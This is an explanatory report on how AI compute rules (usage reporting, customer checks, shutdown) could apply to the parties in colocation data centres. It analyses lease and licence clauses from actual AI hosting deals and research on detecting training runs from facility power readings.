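# Which Party in a Colocation Data Centre Can AI Compute Rules Reach?

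## What is colocation, and which parties stand between the building and the AI model?

In colocation, one company houses its servers in a data centre that another company owns or runs. The facility owner supplies space, electricity, cooling and physical security. The tenant signs the contract, which may be a lease, a licence or a service agreement, installs the servers and decides what runs on them. *Activating the Colo Model*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, links the recent growth of colocation partly to AI, particularly to demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models.

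Colocation differs from a company's own data centre, where one firm runs the building and the machines for its own needs, and from cloud service, where the provider also supplies the servers. The US standards agency NIST, in *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, defines the basic form of cloud service as one in which the customer chooses its own operating system and applications but "does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure". A colocation tenant does manage the underlying infrastructure, including the hardware in its racks. EU law makes the same distinctions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets up energy reporting for data centres, separates "enterprise", "colocation" and "co-hosting" sites; in a co-hosting site the operator provides both the building and the IT equipment as a service.

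One rack can fall under two of these headings. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, often rents floor space as a colocation tenant and sells computing from it as a cloud provider. A rule for "cloud providers" and a rule for "data centres" may therefore refer to different companies at the same address.

### Why governments look to computing power

Frontier AI models depend on bulky, expensive hardware that uses a lot of electricity, which makes it harder to copy and easier to observe from outside than software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulation on this difference: developers train the most advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many rent because few can afford to build such sites. The companies that rent out the chips could give a regulator a second source of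 information, which matters because developers' reports about themselves may not be reliable.

Researchers can also count chips, at least roughly. The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock from chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts every type of chip into equivalents of one Nvidia GPU, the H100, based on the peak number of operations each can perform. By its estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could not simply turn these figures into a register, because Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria and does not track which country the chips are in.

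Three duties come up repeatedly in proposals and rules:

- **Usage reporting** obliges a company to tell an authority how much computing a site holds or what customers use it for. Malaysia's trade minister announced a version in November 2026, under which data centres must disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
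- **Know-your-customer (KYC) checks** oblige a company to verify who a customer is, who owns it and, in some versions, what it will do with the service. Under a US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips, exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make, as the *National Law Review* explained in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
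- **Shutdown** obliges a company to cut off a customer or a particular computation when an authority orders it or when the customer breaks a rule.

Heim and colleagues would place comparable duties on "compute providers", a term they use in two ways. In the main text, compute providers are firms that make computing resources available to AI developers. A footnote focuses on entities that "own and operate data centers". Both descriptions fit Amazon or Google in a self-built site. In colocation they can fit different companies, because the neocloud makes computing available from a building it does not own, while the facility owner may own and operate the data centre without providing any computing. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could carry out such duties because they already have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is used. A facility owner has billing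 information for space and power, but does not own the hardware.

### An example: one hall, one tenant

In a hypothetical case, a facility owner runs a hall that draws 18 megawatts and has a single tenant, a neocloud. The neocloud leases its chips from a financing vehicle, a company set up only to buy and hold them, which borrowed most of the purchase price. The neocloud sells the hall's computing to a reseller, which sells it to a model developer that trains a large language model there.

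Eighteen megawatts would support about 13,000 H100 chips. Each H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need power too.

### From the power line to the model

The electricity utility is the first party in the chain. It owns the lines up to the site but nothing inside it. Cutting the supply would affect every customer in the building and might not stop the computing straight away. *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT*, by the US colocation company CoreSite, describes the usual defences: more than one utility feed, batteries that bridge an interruption, and generators. In the example, if the utility were ordered to disconnect the site, the training run would at first continue on generator power.

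The facility owner has the building, electrical plant and cooling system, as well as the guards, cameras and entry log. CoreSite places the boundary at the rack, with the data centre company responsible for the site's power, cooling, physical security and connectivity, and the customer responsible for its servers and everything on them. CoreSite adds that it does not access or manage its customers' systems or data. Trade bodies describe the same arrangement. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), in *Energy Efficiency Directive*, notes that colocation operators neither own their clients' IT equipment nor have access to it, and the German internet industry association eco points out that data centres have no direct control over how heavily customers use their machines. These bodies have an interest in saying so, since they use the point to argue for lighter duties on their members,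 but their description of the usual arrangement is still sound.

The facility owner can cut electricity or cooling to the hall and pull the network cables, but it cannot log in to the servers, see which model is being trained, or stop one job while leaving others running. Whether it may lawfully cut anything depends on its contract with the tenant.

Sometimes the company that owns the building does not run it. The EU's reporting form has separate entries for the owner's and operator's names, and the European Commission places the duty to report on the operator. Where the two differ, the operator controls the guards and the switches. The owner may have little more than a property title and a right to collect rent, and it would have to act through its agreement with the operator. In the invented hall, one company owns and runs the building.

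The next party is the tenant. In 2025 Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, signed three ten-year colocation leases with the data centre company TeraWulf, one of them for an expansion at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in western New York. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised Fluidstack, reports that the contracts are worth about $6.7 billion and cover more than 360 megawatts. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, so it also has a financial stake in whether Fluidstack keeps its space. A tenant such as Fluidstack normally administers the servers, so it can shut down a single machine or close a single customer's account, while the facility owner cannot.

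A model developer can also be the tenant. Anthropic signed a 20-year lease for space at TeraWulf's campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, with an expected value of about $19 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf*. No neocloud or reseller stands between the building and the developer, so the facility owner knows from the lease who will use the space.

The tenant does not have to own the chips. In February 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Valor set up a vehicle to buy $5.4 billion of GPUs and lease them to SpaceX for five years. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of the transaction, describes the lease as "triple-net", meaning that the party using the asset also pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep. The vehicle owns the chips but has almost no role in running them. The deal covers chips, not floor space, but a neocloud could install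 chips leased on the same terms in a rented hall. Such an arrangement fits poorly with EU law, because the European Commission defines a colocation customer as one who "owns and manages" the equipment, and a neocloud with leased chips only manages it.

Lenders finance the hardware owner. In the SpaceX deal, Apollo led $3.5 billion of first-lien debt, which gives the lenders first claim on the pledged assets if the borrower defaults. While the borrower keeps paying, the lenders cannot turn the machines off. After a default, they may be entitled to remove the machines, which would end the computing, but someone would still have to let them into the building. Morgan Lewis warns that the bankruptcy of either party to a colocation contract can delay the recovery of equipment or expose it to creditors' claims, and advises the parties to settle these questions in the contract.

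The tenant's customer may be another seller. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some of its computing from neoclouds and rents it out again. *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, follows one cluster through such a chain: a neocloud borrows against a long contract, buys GPU systems and installs them in a leased building; a large cloud company contracts for the capacity; and a model developer uses it through that cloud company. Creative Strategies is concerned that market statistics can count the same rack several times. Requiring every seller in the chain to report would also lead to double counting unless each report identified the machines. In the invented hall, the reseller owns no hardware, but it can suspend the developer's account if the neocloud has left account management to it.

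The end user, the company whose models run on the chips, is the party furthest from the building. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing they use. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses the world's AI chips, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The end user owns its model and data and can stop its own training run at any moment, but it has no control over the rest of the hall.

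### Four meanings of "holding the hardware"

A rule addressed to "whoever holds the chips" would be ambiguous, because the phrase covers at least four different relationships to the chips. In the invented hall, a different company has each of these relationships.

| Sense | What it consists of | Who has it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Legal ownership, with the right to sell the machines or pledge them for a loan | The financing vehicle |
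| Legal possession | The right to keep and use the machines for now, usually under a lease | The neocloud |
| Physical custody | Power over the machines' surroundings: doors, electricity, cables | The facility owner |
| Logical control | The ability to log in and decide what the machines run | The model developer |

The last two rows are simplified. A neocloud that rents out whole machines may let the developer choose everything from the operating system upwards, but it will normally keep a way to reset the machines and take them back. Both companies then have logical control, at different levels. Custody can also be shared. CoreSite mentions private cages and locked racks that the customer manages itself, inside a building where the data centre company still controls the outer doors and the power.

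The wording of a contract can also shift possession. Morgan Lewis recommends "clear bailment language" for costly GPUs. In a bailment, one party legally holds goods that belong to another, as a warehouse does. A facility owner that agrees to this takes on some legal possession as well as custody.

The reseller is not in the table because it does not hold the hardware in any of the four senses. Yet it may be the only company other than the developer that knows the developer's name and how the developer pays. A KYC check based on who holds the hardware could miss the reseller.

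### How much AI computing sits in colocation

There appears to be no public figure for the share of AI computing alone that sits in colocation sites. The nearest comes from the market research firm DC Byte, whose *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) puts about 34% of the live capacity of ten large cloud and internet companies in colocation sites at the end of 2025, roughly double the share eight years earlier. Colocation made up about 44% of the capacity these companies had committed to or were building. The colocation share varied widely by company, from around 12% at Meta, 20% at Google, 30% at Amazon's cloud division and 40% at Microsoft to nearly 100% at Oracle, CoreWeave, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

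Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that the largest operators had 48% of world data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and leased a little over two-fifths of that share. Other colocation made up a further 20% of world capacity, so about 40% was in leased or colocation space. The leased and colocation figures both include ordinary business computing and storage, and "leased" may cover buildings where the tenant runs the power and cooling itself.

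The share for AI could be higher or lower than these figures. It could be lower because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft hold a large part of the world's AI chips and still own most of the capacity they operate. It could be higher because most neoclouds choose colocation, often in halls built to their specification, according to Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years*. Some frontier developers depend heavily on companies that use colocation. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of computing, and nearly all of Oracle's and CoreWeave's capacity is in other companies' buildings, according to DC Byte's figures.

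## What does a colocation contract let the facility owner and the tenant each control?

The contract largely determines whether a facility owner may lawfully cut the electricity to a hall, enter it, ask who uses the machines, or tell anyone else what it finds out. These terms vary widely, and a customer that rents one rack usually gets weaker ones than a neocloud that fills a building.

### Leases, licences and service agreements

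In retail colocation, many customers share a building, and each rents a rack, a locked cabinet or a cage. In wholesale colocation, one tenant rents one or more whole halls, while the facility owner still runs the power and cooling. A tenant can also lease an entire building on triple-net terms. Such a tenant often runs the electrical plant and hires the guards itself, so the owner has little physical custody of anything inside the building.

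Each of these commercial arrangements can take more than one legal form. *Behind the Walls of a Digital Palace* (Booth, 2024), by a real estate partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, compares the documents. A lease gives the tenant a legal interest in real estate, while a colocation agreement typically gives only a licence, which is permission to keep equipment in a designated place. A master services agreement typically contains a licence too, and can cover many sites through short order forms. Booth likens shared colocation to a hotel, because the customer is buying services more than space.

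The difference between a lease and a licence matters most when the parties are in dispute. A tenant under a lease has exclusive possession, so a landlord generally needs a court order to evict it, although some US states let commercial landlords change the locks after a default. A licensee does not have exclusive possession, so once the licence ends the facility owner can usually deactivate the key cards without going to court first. Booth mentions easier termination as one reason data centre owners like licences.

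In H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement* (2024) with The Cloud Minders, the customer accepts a "non-exclusive revocable license" and agrees that it has no rights as a tenant. Although the license is revocable, H5 can end the arrangement without a reason only when no service order is in force. Otherwise it needs one of the grounds listed in the agreement. H5 signs on behalf of local affiliates, and only the affiliate that owns or operates the building is liable to the customer. That affiliate may itself be leasing the building.

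The size of the space and the title of the document don't settle a colocation contract's legal form. Los Angeles County uses a licence for a data hall with 870 kilowatts of power, where its own staff work every day. Cooley describes the contracts between TeraWulf and Fluidstack as "colocation lease agreements", while other companies sign "hosting agreements" for much the same thing. A rule addressed to "landlords" could fail to cover H5, and one addressed to "colocation service providers" could fail to cover a company that leases out whole halls.

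### Three AI hosting deals

Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, made public a redacted lease between the data centre developer and the neocloud CoreWeave. An Applied Digital subsidiary is the landlord, and the parent company guarantees its obligations. CoreWeave leases six halls, each with 25 megawatts for its equipment. The landlord maintains the electrical and cooling plant and provides guards, key cards and cameras. The lease is not triple-net because the landlord pays the property tax, though CoreWeave pays for all the electricity the building uses.

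CoreWeave is also a tenant of Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI hosting. In 2024 Core Scientific announced contracts to host about 200 megawatts of CoreWeave's computing over initial terms of 12 years. Core Scientific owns and operates the sites, and CoreWeave owns the chips, according to Fierce Network's *Core Scientific provide infrastructure for CoreWeave computing*. For a further 70 megawatts, Core Scientific agreed to fund $104 million of the building work, or about $1.5 million per megawatt, and CoreWeave is also contributing. A tenant may therefore pay for part of the facility that its landlord runs.

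Core Scientific and CoreWeave nearly merged, which would have put physical custody and logical control in one group. Core Scientific (2025) terminated the merger agreement in October 2025 after failing to win its shareholders' approval. Within months it was relying on the separation in court to defend itself against Malikie Innovations' patent claims over bitcoin mining at data centres. According to Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Points to CoreWeave in Patent Suit* (2026), Core Scientific replied that it lets CoreWeave use space for computing, that the suit concerns equipment CoreWeave placed there, and that CoreWeave should answer for any infringement. This is one litigant's argument rather than a ruling, but a facility owner accused of breaking an AI compute rule would probably argue the same.

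TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) describes more layers of leases at a campus in western New York. Somerset Operating Company owns the land and leases part of it to Terawulf Brookings, which sublets to Akela Data. Akela owns the building and leases space in it to Fluidstack. Google signs the agreement alongside Akela and Fluidstack to secure a right to take over Fluidstack's lease. The equipment in the halls may belong to Google, to Fluidstack's customers or to another company that holds title for a customer. Fluidstack may also provide "colocation and managed services" to customers that need 200 megawatts or more, in which case it hosts other companies' machines.

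The number of layers of leasing varies from site to site. For Abernathy, Texas, TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) identifies Aligned as the owner of the land and Fluidstack's landlord as Aligned's tenant. In a similar agreement for Colorado City, Texas, from the Law Insider contract database, Fluidstack's landlord owns the land.

Model developers sign a separate contract further down the chain. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers a "bare metal environment", in which the customer rents whole physical machines, and lists only CoreWeave and OpenAI as parties. A facility owner that is not a party to such an agreement normally has no contractual claim against the developer, so it has to raise any objection to the developer's activities with its own tenant.

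### Equipment, entry and remote hands

In CoreWeave's lease, Applied Digital agreed to define the tenant's property as everything installed by or for CoreWeave, except equipment that the landlord's group owns, leases or licenses. The definition expressly covers machines "actually owned by a third party", so it protects a leasing company's chips as well as CoreWeave's own. But it does not require anyone to tell Applied Digital which chips belong to whom. This matters because, according to Booth, data centre users frequently lease computing equipment and some leave its maintenance to the leasing company.

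A facility owner may still gain a claim on the machines if the customer stops paying. After giving notice, H5 Data Centers may take a customer's equipment, store it, and sell it to cover the debt. A financing vehicle that owned the chips would object to such a clause, and Morgan Lewis suggests that parties consider waiving liens, which are claims on property that secure a debt. Applied Digital agreed to sign a "Landlord Waiver" alongside CoreWeave's lease. The public filing omits the waiver's text, but landlords normally use such documents to give up claims on a tenant's equipment so that the tenant's lenders come first.

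Tenants have the strongest entry rights in large leases. CoreWeave may use its halls at any hour "without hindrance from Landlord", subject to the other terms of the lease. Booth describes even stricter leases, the most restrictive of which let the owner enter certain areas only in specified and limited types of emergency. In a single-tenant building with particularly sensitive information, the tenant may keep out people it has not approved even during an emergency. An owner bound by such a lease could not enter the hall to count servers, or bring in an inspector who lacked a separate legal power to enter.

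The tenant chooses who may visit on its behalf, but the facility owner still controls the doors and checks people as they enter. The standard policies of the data centre operator STACK (2026) let a tenant appoint up to three administrators, who decide which of its representatives are on the access list. Under an earlier edition, STACK (2025), access cards are personal, misuse can lead to removal from the building, and a tenant may "at no time" let anyone in outside the set procedure. Applied Digital also has cameras inside CoreWeave's premises, under security rules the two companies agreed. Visitor logs and cameras do not show who is using the machines over the network.

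In retail colocation, the owner has more freedom to act. H5 Data Centers can install missing blanking panels, the plates that cover empty slots in a rack, with or without notice and at the customer's expense. It can also move a customer's equipment to another part of the building if necessary, and the customer must cooperate. Both rights involve physical access to the racks, but neither lets H5 log in to a server.

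Some tenants have no staff on site and pay the data centre's technicians to work on their machines, a service known as "remote hands" or "smart hands". Pillsbury, a US law firm, advises customers to specify the hours, costs and access procedures for this work. Booth adds that the service does not normally give the owner access to the customer's data. A technician who swaps a failed component can read the model and serial number on the machine, so the owner may know more about the hardware than its formal inspection rights would suggest. But the technician works on the tenant's instructions, so the owner would need some other basis in the contract to unplug a server on its own initiative.

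### Electricity and network connections

Power clauses give the facility owner its most dependable information about a tenant. Morgan Lewis recommends that contracts define "critical power", the electricity allocated to the customer's equipment, and state whether the customer pays for reserved capacity or actual use. CoreWeave pays rent based on the 25 megawatts reserved for each hall and also reimburses the cost of the electricity it uses. Under the lease, each hall's limit is measured at the power distribution units that serve only that hall. Applied Digital can therefore tell a busy hall from an idle one, but it cannot tell CoreWeave's customers apart from this figure.

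H5 Data Centers measures the current a customer draws on each circuit and limits it to 80% of the circuit's rating. It also bars customers from bringing in their own power supply. Both rules exist to prevent overloads. Booth notes that data centre operators continuously monitor the electrical load of the computing equipment so that cooling keeps up. A facility owner would therefore not need new meters to report a tenant's power use, but it would need permission to share the readings, which depends on the confidentiality clause.

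Network clauses divide control more evenly. Under its lease with Applied Digital, CoreWeave must order every connection between its systems and a telecoms carrier in the building through the landlord. Each connection must run through one of two "meet-me rooms", where carriers and tenants join their cables. The landlord therefore knows which carriers serve the halls and can physically reach the cables. But it has little say over which carriers CoreWeave uses, because it must grant fibre providers that CoreWeave designates a licence on reasonable terms and without charge. H5 disclaims any control over the data its customers transmit.

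### Permitted uses and new laws

Tenants may usually use the space for a very broad range of purposes. STACK requires its tenants to use the premises "solely for lawful purposes". CoreWeave's lease lets it install and run computer equipment and use its halls for "general datacenter use". Apart from rules on matters such as hazardous materials, the lease forbids uses that damage the property or interfere with radio and other signals at the site. None of these terms distinguish AI training from other computing.

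An acceptable use policy, a separate list of what customers may not do, gives the facility owner more discretion, particularly if the owner can change the list. H5 Data Centers requires customers to follow the current version of the policies on its website. It may suspend service for a breach but has no duty to do so, and remains "free to take any such action it sees fit". Applied Digital may also change its house rules, but only for safety, care, cleanliness and good order, and not in a way that raises CoreWeave's costs or interferes with its permitted use. A breach of those rules is generally not a default under the lease. H5 could plausibly add a customer-identification rule to its policies, whereas Applied Digital would struggle to justify one as a matter of good order.

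Compliance clauses make the tenant responsible for the legality of its own operations. CoreWeave must ensure, at its own expense, that its use of the space complies with all applicable laws, including future ones. The duty extends to its contractors, its licensees and any customers that place their own equipment in the halls. The clause does not mention customers who only buy services that run on the equipment, for whom the lease has a separate term, "Tenant Space Customer", but CoreWeave must still serve them lawfully. If a new rule required neoclouds to check their customers, a failure to do so could therefore breach CoreWeave's lease as well as the rule, though Applied Digital would have to learn of the breach before it could act on it.

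H5 Data Centers' contract gives it more options when the law changes. After notifying the customer, it may modify or suspend services as it reasonably determines to be "necessary to comply with any law or regulation". It may also raise prices if a regulatory requirement increases its costs, but the customer then has 30 days to leave without paying an early termination charge. An owner that passed on the cost of compliance would therefore risk losing tenants to competitors the rule doesn't cover.

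CoreWeave's lease bars its landlord, Applied Digital, from taking any action without CoreWeave's consent that would result in a law prohibiting or limiting the agreed use of the premises. It would be hard to prove that one company's lobbying caused a law to pass, but the clause still gives the landlord a reason to stay quiet when legislators ask data centre owners for their views on AI compute rules.

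### Subletting, confidentiality and audit

Subletting clauses are the closest thing to a know-your-customer (KYC) check in existing contracts. A customer of H5 Data Centers may resell space to its own clients after giving written notice. On request, the customer must identify every client with equipment in its space. It must also get each client's written agreement to the same restrictions (a flow-down clause), and clients may not resell further without H5's consent. H5 can treat anything a client does as the customer's own act.

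In the lease with Applied Digital, a "transfer" includes a sublease, certain changes of control and any agreement that lets a third party occupy or use part of the space. A formal request for consent must include the newcomer's name, address and financial statements, along with the main terms of the deal. The landlord may also ask for reasonable information about direct and indirect ownership. A KYC rule would require much the same facts, but the landlord collects them mainly to judge whether the newcomer can pay. The lease also provides for some permitted transfers, but the filing redacts their definition.

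Both contracts deal with companies that take space or bring machines. H5 has a right to the names of clients "with equipment" in the customer's space. A developer that rents CoreWeave's servers over the network does not obviously occupy or use the hall. In the previous section's invented hall, such clauses might reveal the neocloud but would probably miss the reseller and the developer. CoreWeave's lease also sets criteria for an acceptable new counterparty on the landlord's side, which include not being under sanctions and not competing with CoreWeave.

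Even the tenant's name can be secret. In May 2026 the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for an AI data centre in Texas but declined to name the tenant, calling it only a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The parties to the agreement at TeraWulf's campus must keep its existence confidential, except for disclosures that securities law requires.

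Confidentiality clauses normally allow disclosures that the law requires. Akela, Fluidstack and Google may disclose information when a subpoena or law requires it, provided they first notify the other party if the law permits. H5 Data Centers may also disclose what it must to avoid breaking the law, after notifying the customer. These exceptions would cover a statutory reporting duty, but an owner that volunteers a mere suspicion to an authority may well be in breach. The notice requirement could also alert a tenant under investigation, and Pillsbury's *Five Legal Provisions to Negotiate in a Colocation Agreement* lists notification of law enforcement requests among the points to negotiate.

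H5 is already allowed to give the names and addresses of its customers, and of their clients, to authorities that collect property tax on equipment. At its Phoenix site, customers also agree to supply information about their capital investment there, including capital leases of equipment, in connection with a state tax exemption. Data centre companies can evidently obtain details of a tenant's hardware and its financing when they have a tax reason to ask.

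Audit rights mostly serve the customer, which needs to verify that the building is secure. CoreSite, for example, keeps a visitor log and compliance documents that customers can use in their own audits. H5's main agreement has no clause letting H5 examine what its customers run. Booth remarks that an owner has no access to users' data and would not know which regulatory certifications a user needs unless the user told it. Owners would likewise depend on users to answer most questions about AI workloads.

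### Suspension and termination

Suspension stops the service while the contract continues. Pillsbury lists the usual grounds as non-payment, safety risks, security threats and unlawful use. Morgan Lewis adds that some owners can suspend or terminate because they perceive a financial risk, and advises customers to negotiate objective triggers and time to fix the problem.

H5 Data Centers can suspend or terminate service on broad grounds. It can suspend all services, including entry to the building, five business days after notice of an unpaid bill. It can act immediately if a serious breach is interfering with or damaging its property, and terminate if the customer does not fix the problem within 24 hours of notice. It may also terminate after reasonable notice if a regulator or government orders it to suspend service, though such an order may raise problems that no contract can settle. H5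 excludes liability for almost all losses from an interruption and offers only service credits, which reduce future bills, so a mistaken suspension would cost H5 little even if it ruined the customer.

A landlord under a large lease risks more by cutting a tenant's power. Applied Digital promised not to take any action that would reduce the electricity or water capacity due under CoreWeave's lease without CoreWeave's consent. The promise seems meant to protect the site's allocation from the utility, but if Applied Digital switched off a hall without a clear contractual ground, CoreWeave could also invoke it, along with its right to use the halls without hindrance. Whether Akela may suspend Fluidstack's power depends on a lease whose text TeraWulf left out of its public filing. The agreement with Google largely preserves Akela's other remedies against Fluidstack, so any suspension right in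 that lease would survive.

Termination is slower, and at TeraWulf's campus it may not stop the computing. If Fluidstack misses a payment, Akela must notify Google before seeking to terminate the lease, and Google has 15 days to say it will pay. If the default stands, or if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Google has a further 30 days to verify the facts and choose whether to replace Fluidstack as tenant or let the lease end and pay a termination fee. After a missed payment, it can also postpone the decision by covering the unpaid rent. During the first six years, however, Google must take over the lease if the installed equipment could draw at least half of the agreed capacity.

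For other defaults, which could include unlawful use, Akela must give Google 30 days' notice before terminating, and Google may again step in. It would then have to offer Fluidstack's largest customers up to 12 more months in the halls, on terms to be agreed. The same machines could therefore keep running for the same customer after the original tenant loses its lease.

Tenants can also leave early. CoreWeave may terminate for convenience if it pays all the base rent for the remaining term, so moving out in response to a new rule would be very expensive. Removing the hardware also takes time. H5 gives customers 30 days before it disposes of what they leave behind, and Google may have up to 120 days to collect its equipment after Fluidstack's lease ends.

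### Lenders' rights to take over

Facility owners borrow against their buildings, and a lender that forecloses can become the new landlord or sell the building to one. The tenant's main concern is whether its contract survives. CoreWeave's lease provides for a "subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement". Under it, the lease ranks behind the mortgage, the lender promises not to evict a tenant that meets its obligations, and the tenant accepts whoever takes over as its landlord. Applied Digital names Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, acting for a group of creditors, as the existing mortgage holder. If the bank foreclosed, CoreWeave could expect to keep its halls while custody of the building passed to someone else.

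Customers of H5 Data Centers accept that their contract ranks behind any mortgage or head lease, and H5's agreement does not promise in return that they may stay. At TeraWulf's campus, a separate agreement with the landowner protects Fluidstack if a company above it in the chain of leases defaults, and gives Fluidstack the right to fix the default. Under TeraWulf's agreement, any termination fee from Google goes into a designated account under arrangements with Akela's financiers.

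These provisions keep rent paid and machines running when a company in the chain fails. They also mean that a lender or guarantor may replace a facility owner or tenant a few months after an authority has put pressure on it. The successor normally takes on duties written into the contract, but may not be bound by the old owner's informal promise to cooperate with an authority.

The table sets the clauses against the three duties of usage reporting, KYC checks and shutdown.

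| Clause | Party in control | Duty it helps or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Lease or licence | Tenant under a lease; facility owner under a licence | A licence helps shutdown; a lease slows it |
| Title to equipment | Hardware owner, usually acting through the tenant | Blocks reporting on who owns the chips, unless the tenant must disclose it |
| Entry and inspection | Tenant inside the hall; facility owner at the outer doors | A strict lease blocks hardware counts for reporting |
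| Power limits and metering | Facility owner | Helps reporting of electricity use, but not of its purpose |
| Network connections | Facility owner for the cables; tenant for the choice of carrier | Helps shutdown of a whole hall |
| Remote hands | Tenant gives the instructions; facility owner's staff carry them out | Could help reporting of hardware types |
| Acceptable use | Facility owner in retail colocation; tenant in large leases | Helps KYC and shutdown in retail colocation; little effect elsewhere |
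| Compliance with law | Tenant | Helps all three by making a breach of the law a breach of contract |
| Confidentiality | Both | Blocks voluntary reporting; normally gives way to a legal duty |
| Subletting | Tenant, with notice to the facility owner or its consent | Helps KYC for companies with machines in the hall; misses remote users |
| Audit | Mostly the tenant | Little help with any of the three |
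| Suspension | Facility owner, on agreed grounds | Helps shutdown |
| Termination | Facility owner, after notice and time to remedy | Helps shutdown slowly; a guarantor may keep the site running |
| Change of law | Tenant in CoreWeave's lease; facility owner in H5's agreement | H5's version helps shutdown and lets it pass on the cost of new duties |
| Lenders' and guarantors' rights | Lender or guarantor | Can block shutdown through termination by replacing the failed party |

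## Who can report how much AI computing a colocation site holds and what it is used for?

The facility owner can report how much electricity a tenant's machines use and, in broad terms, what kind of machines they are. The tenant normally knows which chips it has installed. Only the companies with logical control of the chips, which may include the tenant's customers, know what the chips are used for. The information a regulator can get through a reporting law therefore depends on which of these companies the law covers, and several laws and proposals leave that unclear.

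### What the facility owner can observe

Electricity readings are the facility owner's best evidence, and a tenant would find them hard to falsify because the owner controls the meters. Nearly all the electricity servers use turns into heat, so the cooling system gives the owner a second measurement of roughly the same quantity.

A facility owner can also infer a rack's general type from the power and cooling it needs. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a single rack containing 72 B300 GPUs. According to RDP's *GB300 NVL72* (2026), a page from an Indian hardware vendor, the rack draws a sustained 120 kilowatts, weighs 1.36 tonnes and requires liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. The facility owner has to prepare the pipes, power supply and floor before such racks arrive, so it would know roughly what was coming, though not necessarily the exact model or which company owned the racks.

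A data centre's guards and cameras record what goes in and out. A YTL Power data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has 1,000 security cameras, intrusion sensors on the fence and guards at all hours, according to TechNode Global. Records from a site like this could show, for example, that a tenant received 50 racks in March and sent 20 away in June. Removals matter in Malaysia because the trade minister has said that some parties rented data centre space, imported GPUs and then re-exported them, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The owner's records would not cover chips that never reached the building. When chips did arrive, the shipping papers would normally go to the tenant, and the owner would have little reason to open a crate.

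A facility owner that runs the network equipment or sells the connection can also measure the volume of a hall's network traffic. Otherwise, the carrier and the tenant have that figure. Traffic volume is a poor guide to AI training because most of the data in a training run passes between servers over the tenant's own cables. The hall's external links could carry fairly little traffic while every chip in the hall was busy.

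Researchers can estimate how much computing a site holds without entering it. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) does this for a large data centre in Johor, using satellite and drone images, company disclosures and a model that infers power from the cooling equipment. It estimates the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone, at 473 megawatts, and its computing at the equivalent of 584,000 H100 chips. But it lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

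None of these records covers user accounts, jobs or models. If the reseller in the invented hall replaced its customer with another developer overnight, the owner's meters, cameras and visitor logs might show no change.

### Can the building's power meter reveal training?

Many proposals treat training differently from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. A facility owner could help enforce such rules if it could tell the two apart from the electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one meter on the facility's supply would be enough.

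The method relies on the regular power cycle of large training runs. In each step, all the chips first calculate, which uses a lot of power, and then exchange results, which uses less. The cycle repeats about once a second. In the simulations, calculation took up 55–80% of each step, and power fell by about 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such synchronized cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

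Searching for one fixed frequency fails because the rhythm drifts, since a slow chip or an overheated server can delay the whole run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, an algorithm that finds the most likely path of a moving signal through noisy data. They borrowed it from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its detection rate was within 4 percentage points of the best possible on the simulated data.

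The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A facility owner could not run this test on monthly or half-hourly billing data, and might need new meters or at least new settings.

A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for continuous use. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so an honest site would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues dealt with this by combining the windows. For each one they calculated *p*, roughly the share of training-free windows that scored at least as high, and converted it into a weight of evidence:

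*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

The test multiplies these weights together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five in a row would be enough to raise the alarm. A window with *p* = 1 halves the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, the test raised three false alarms.

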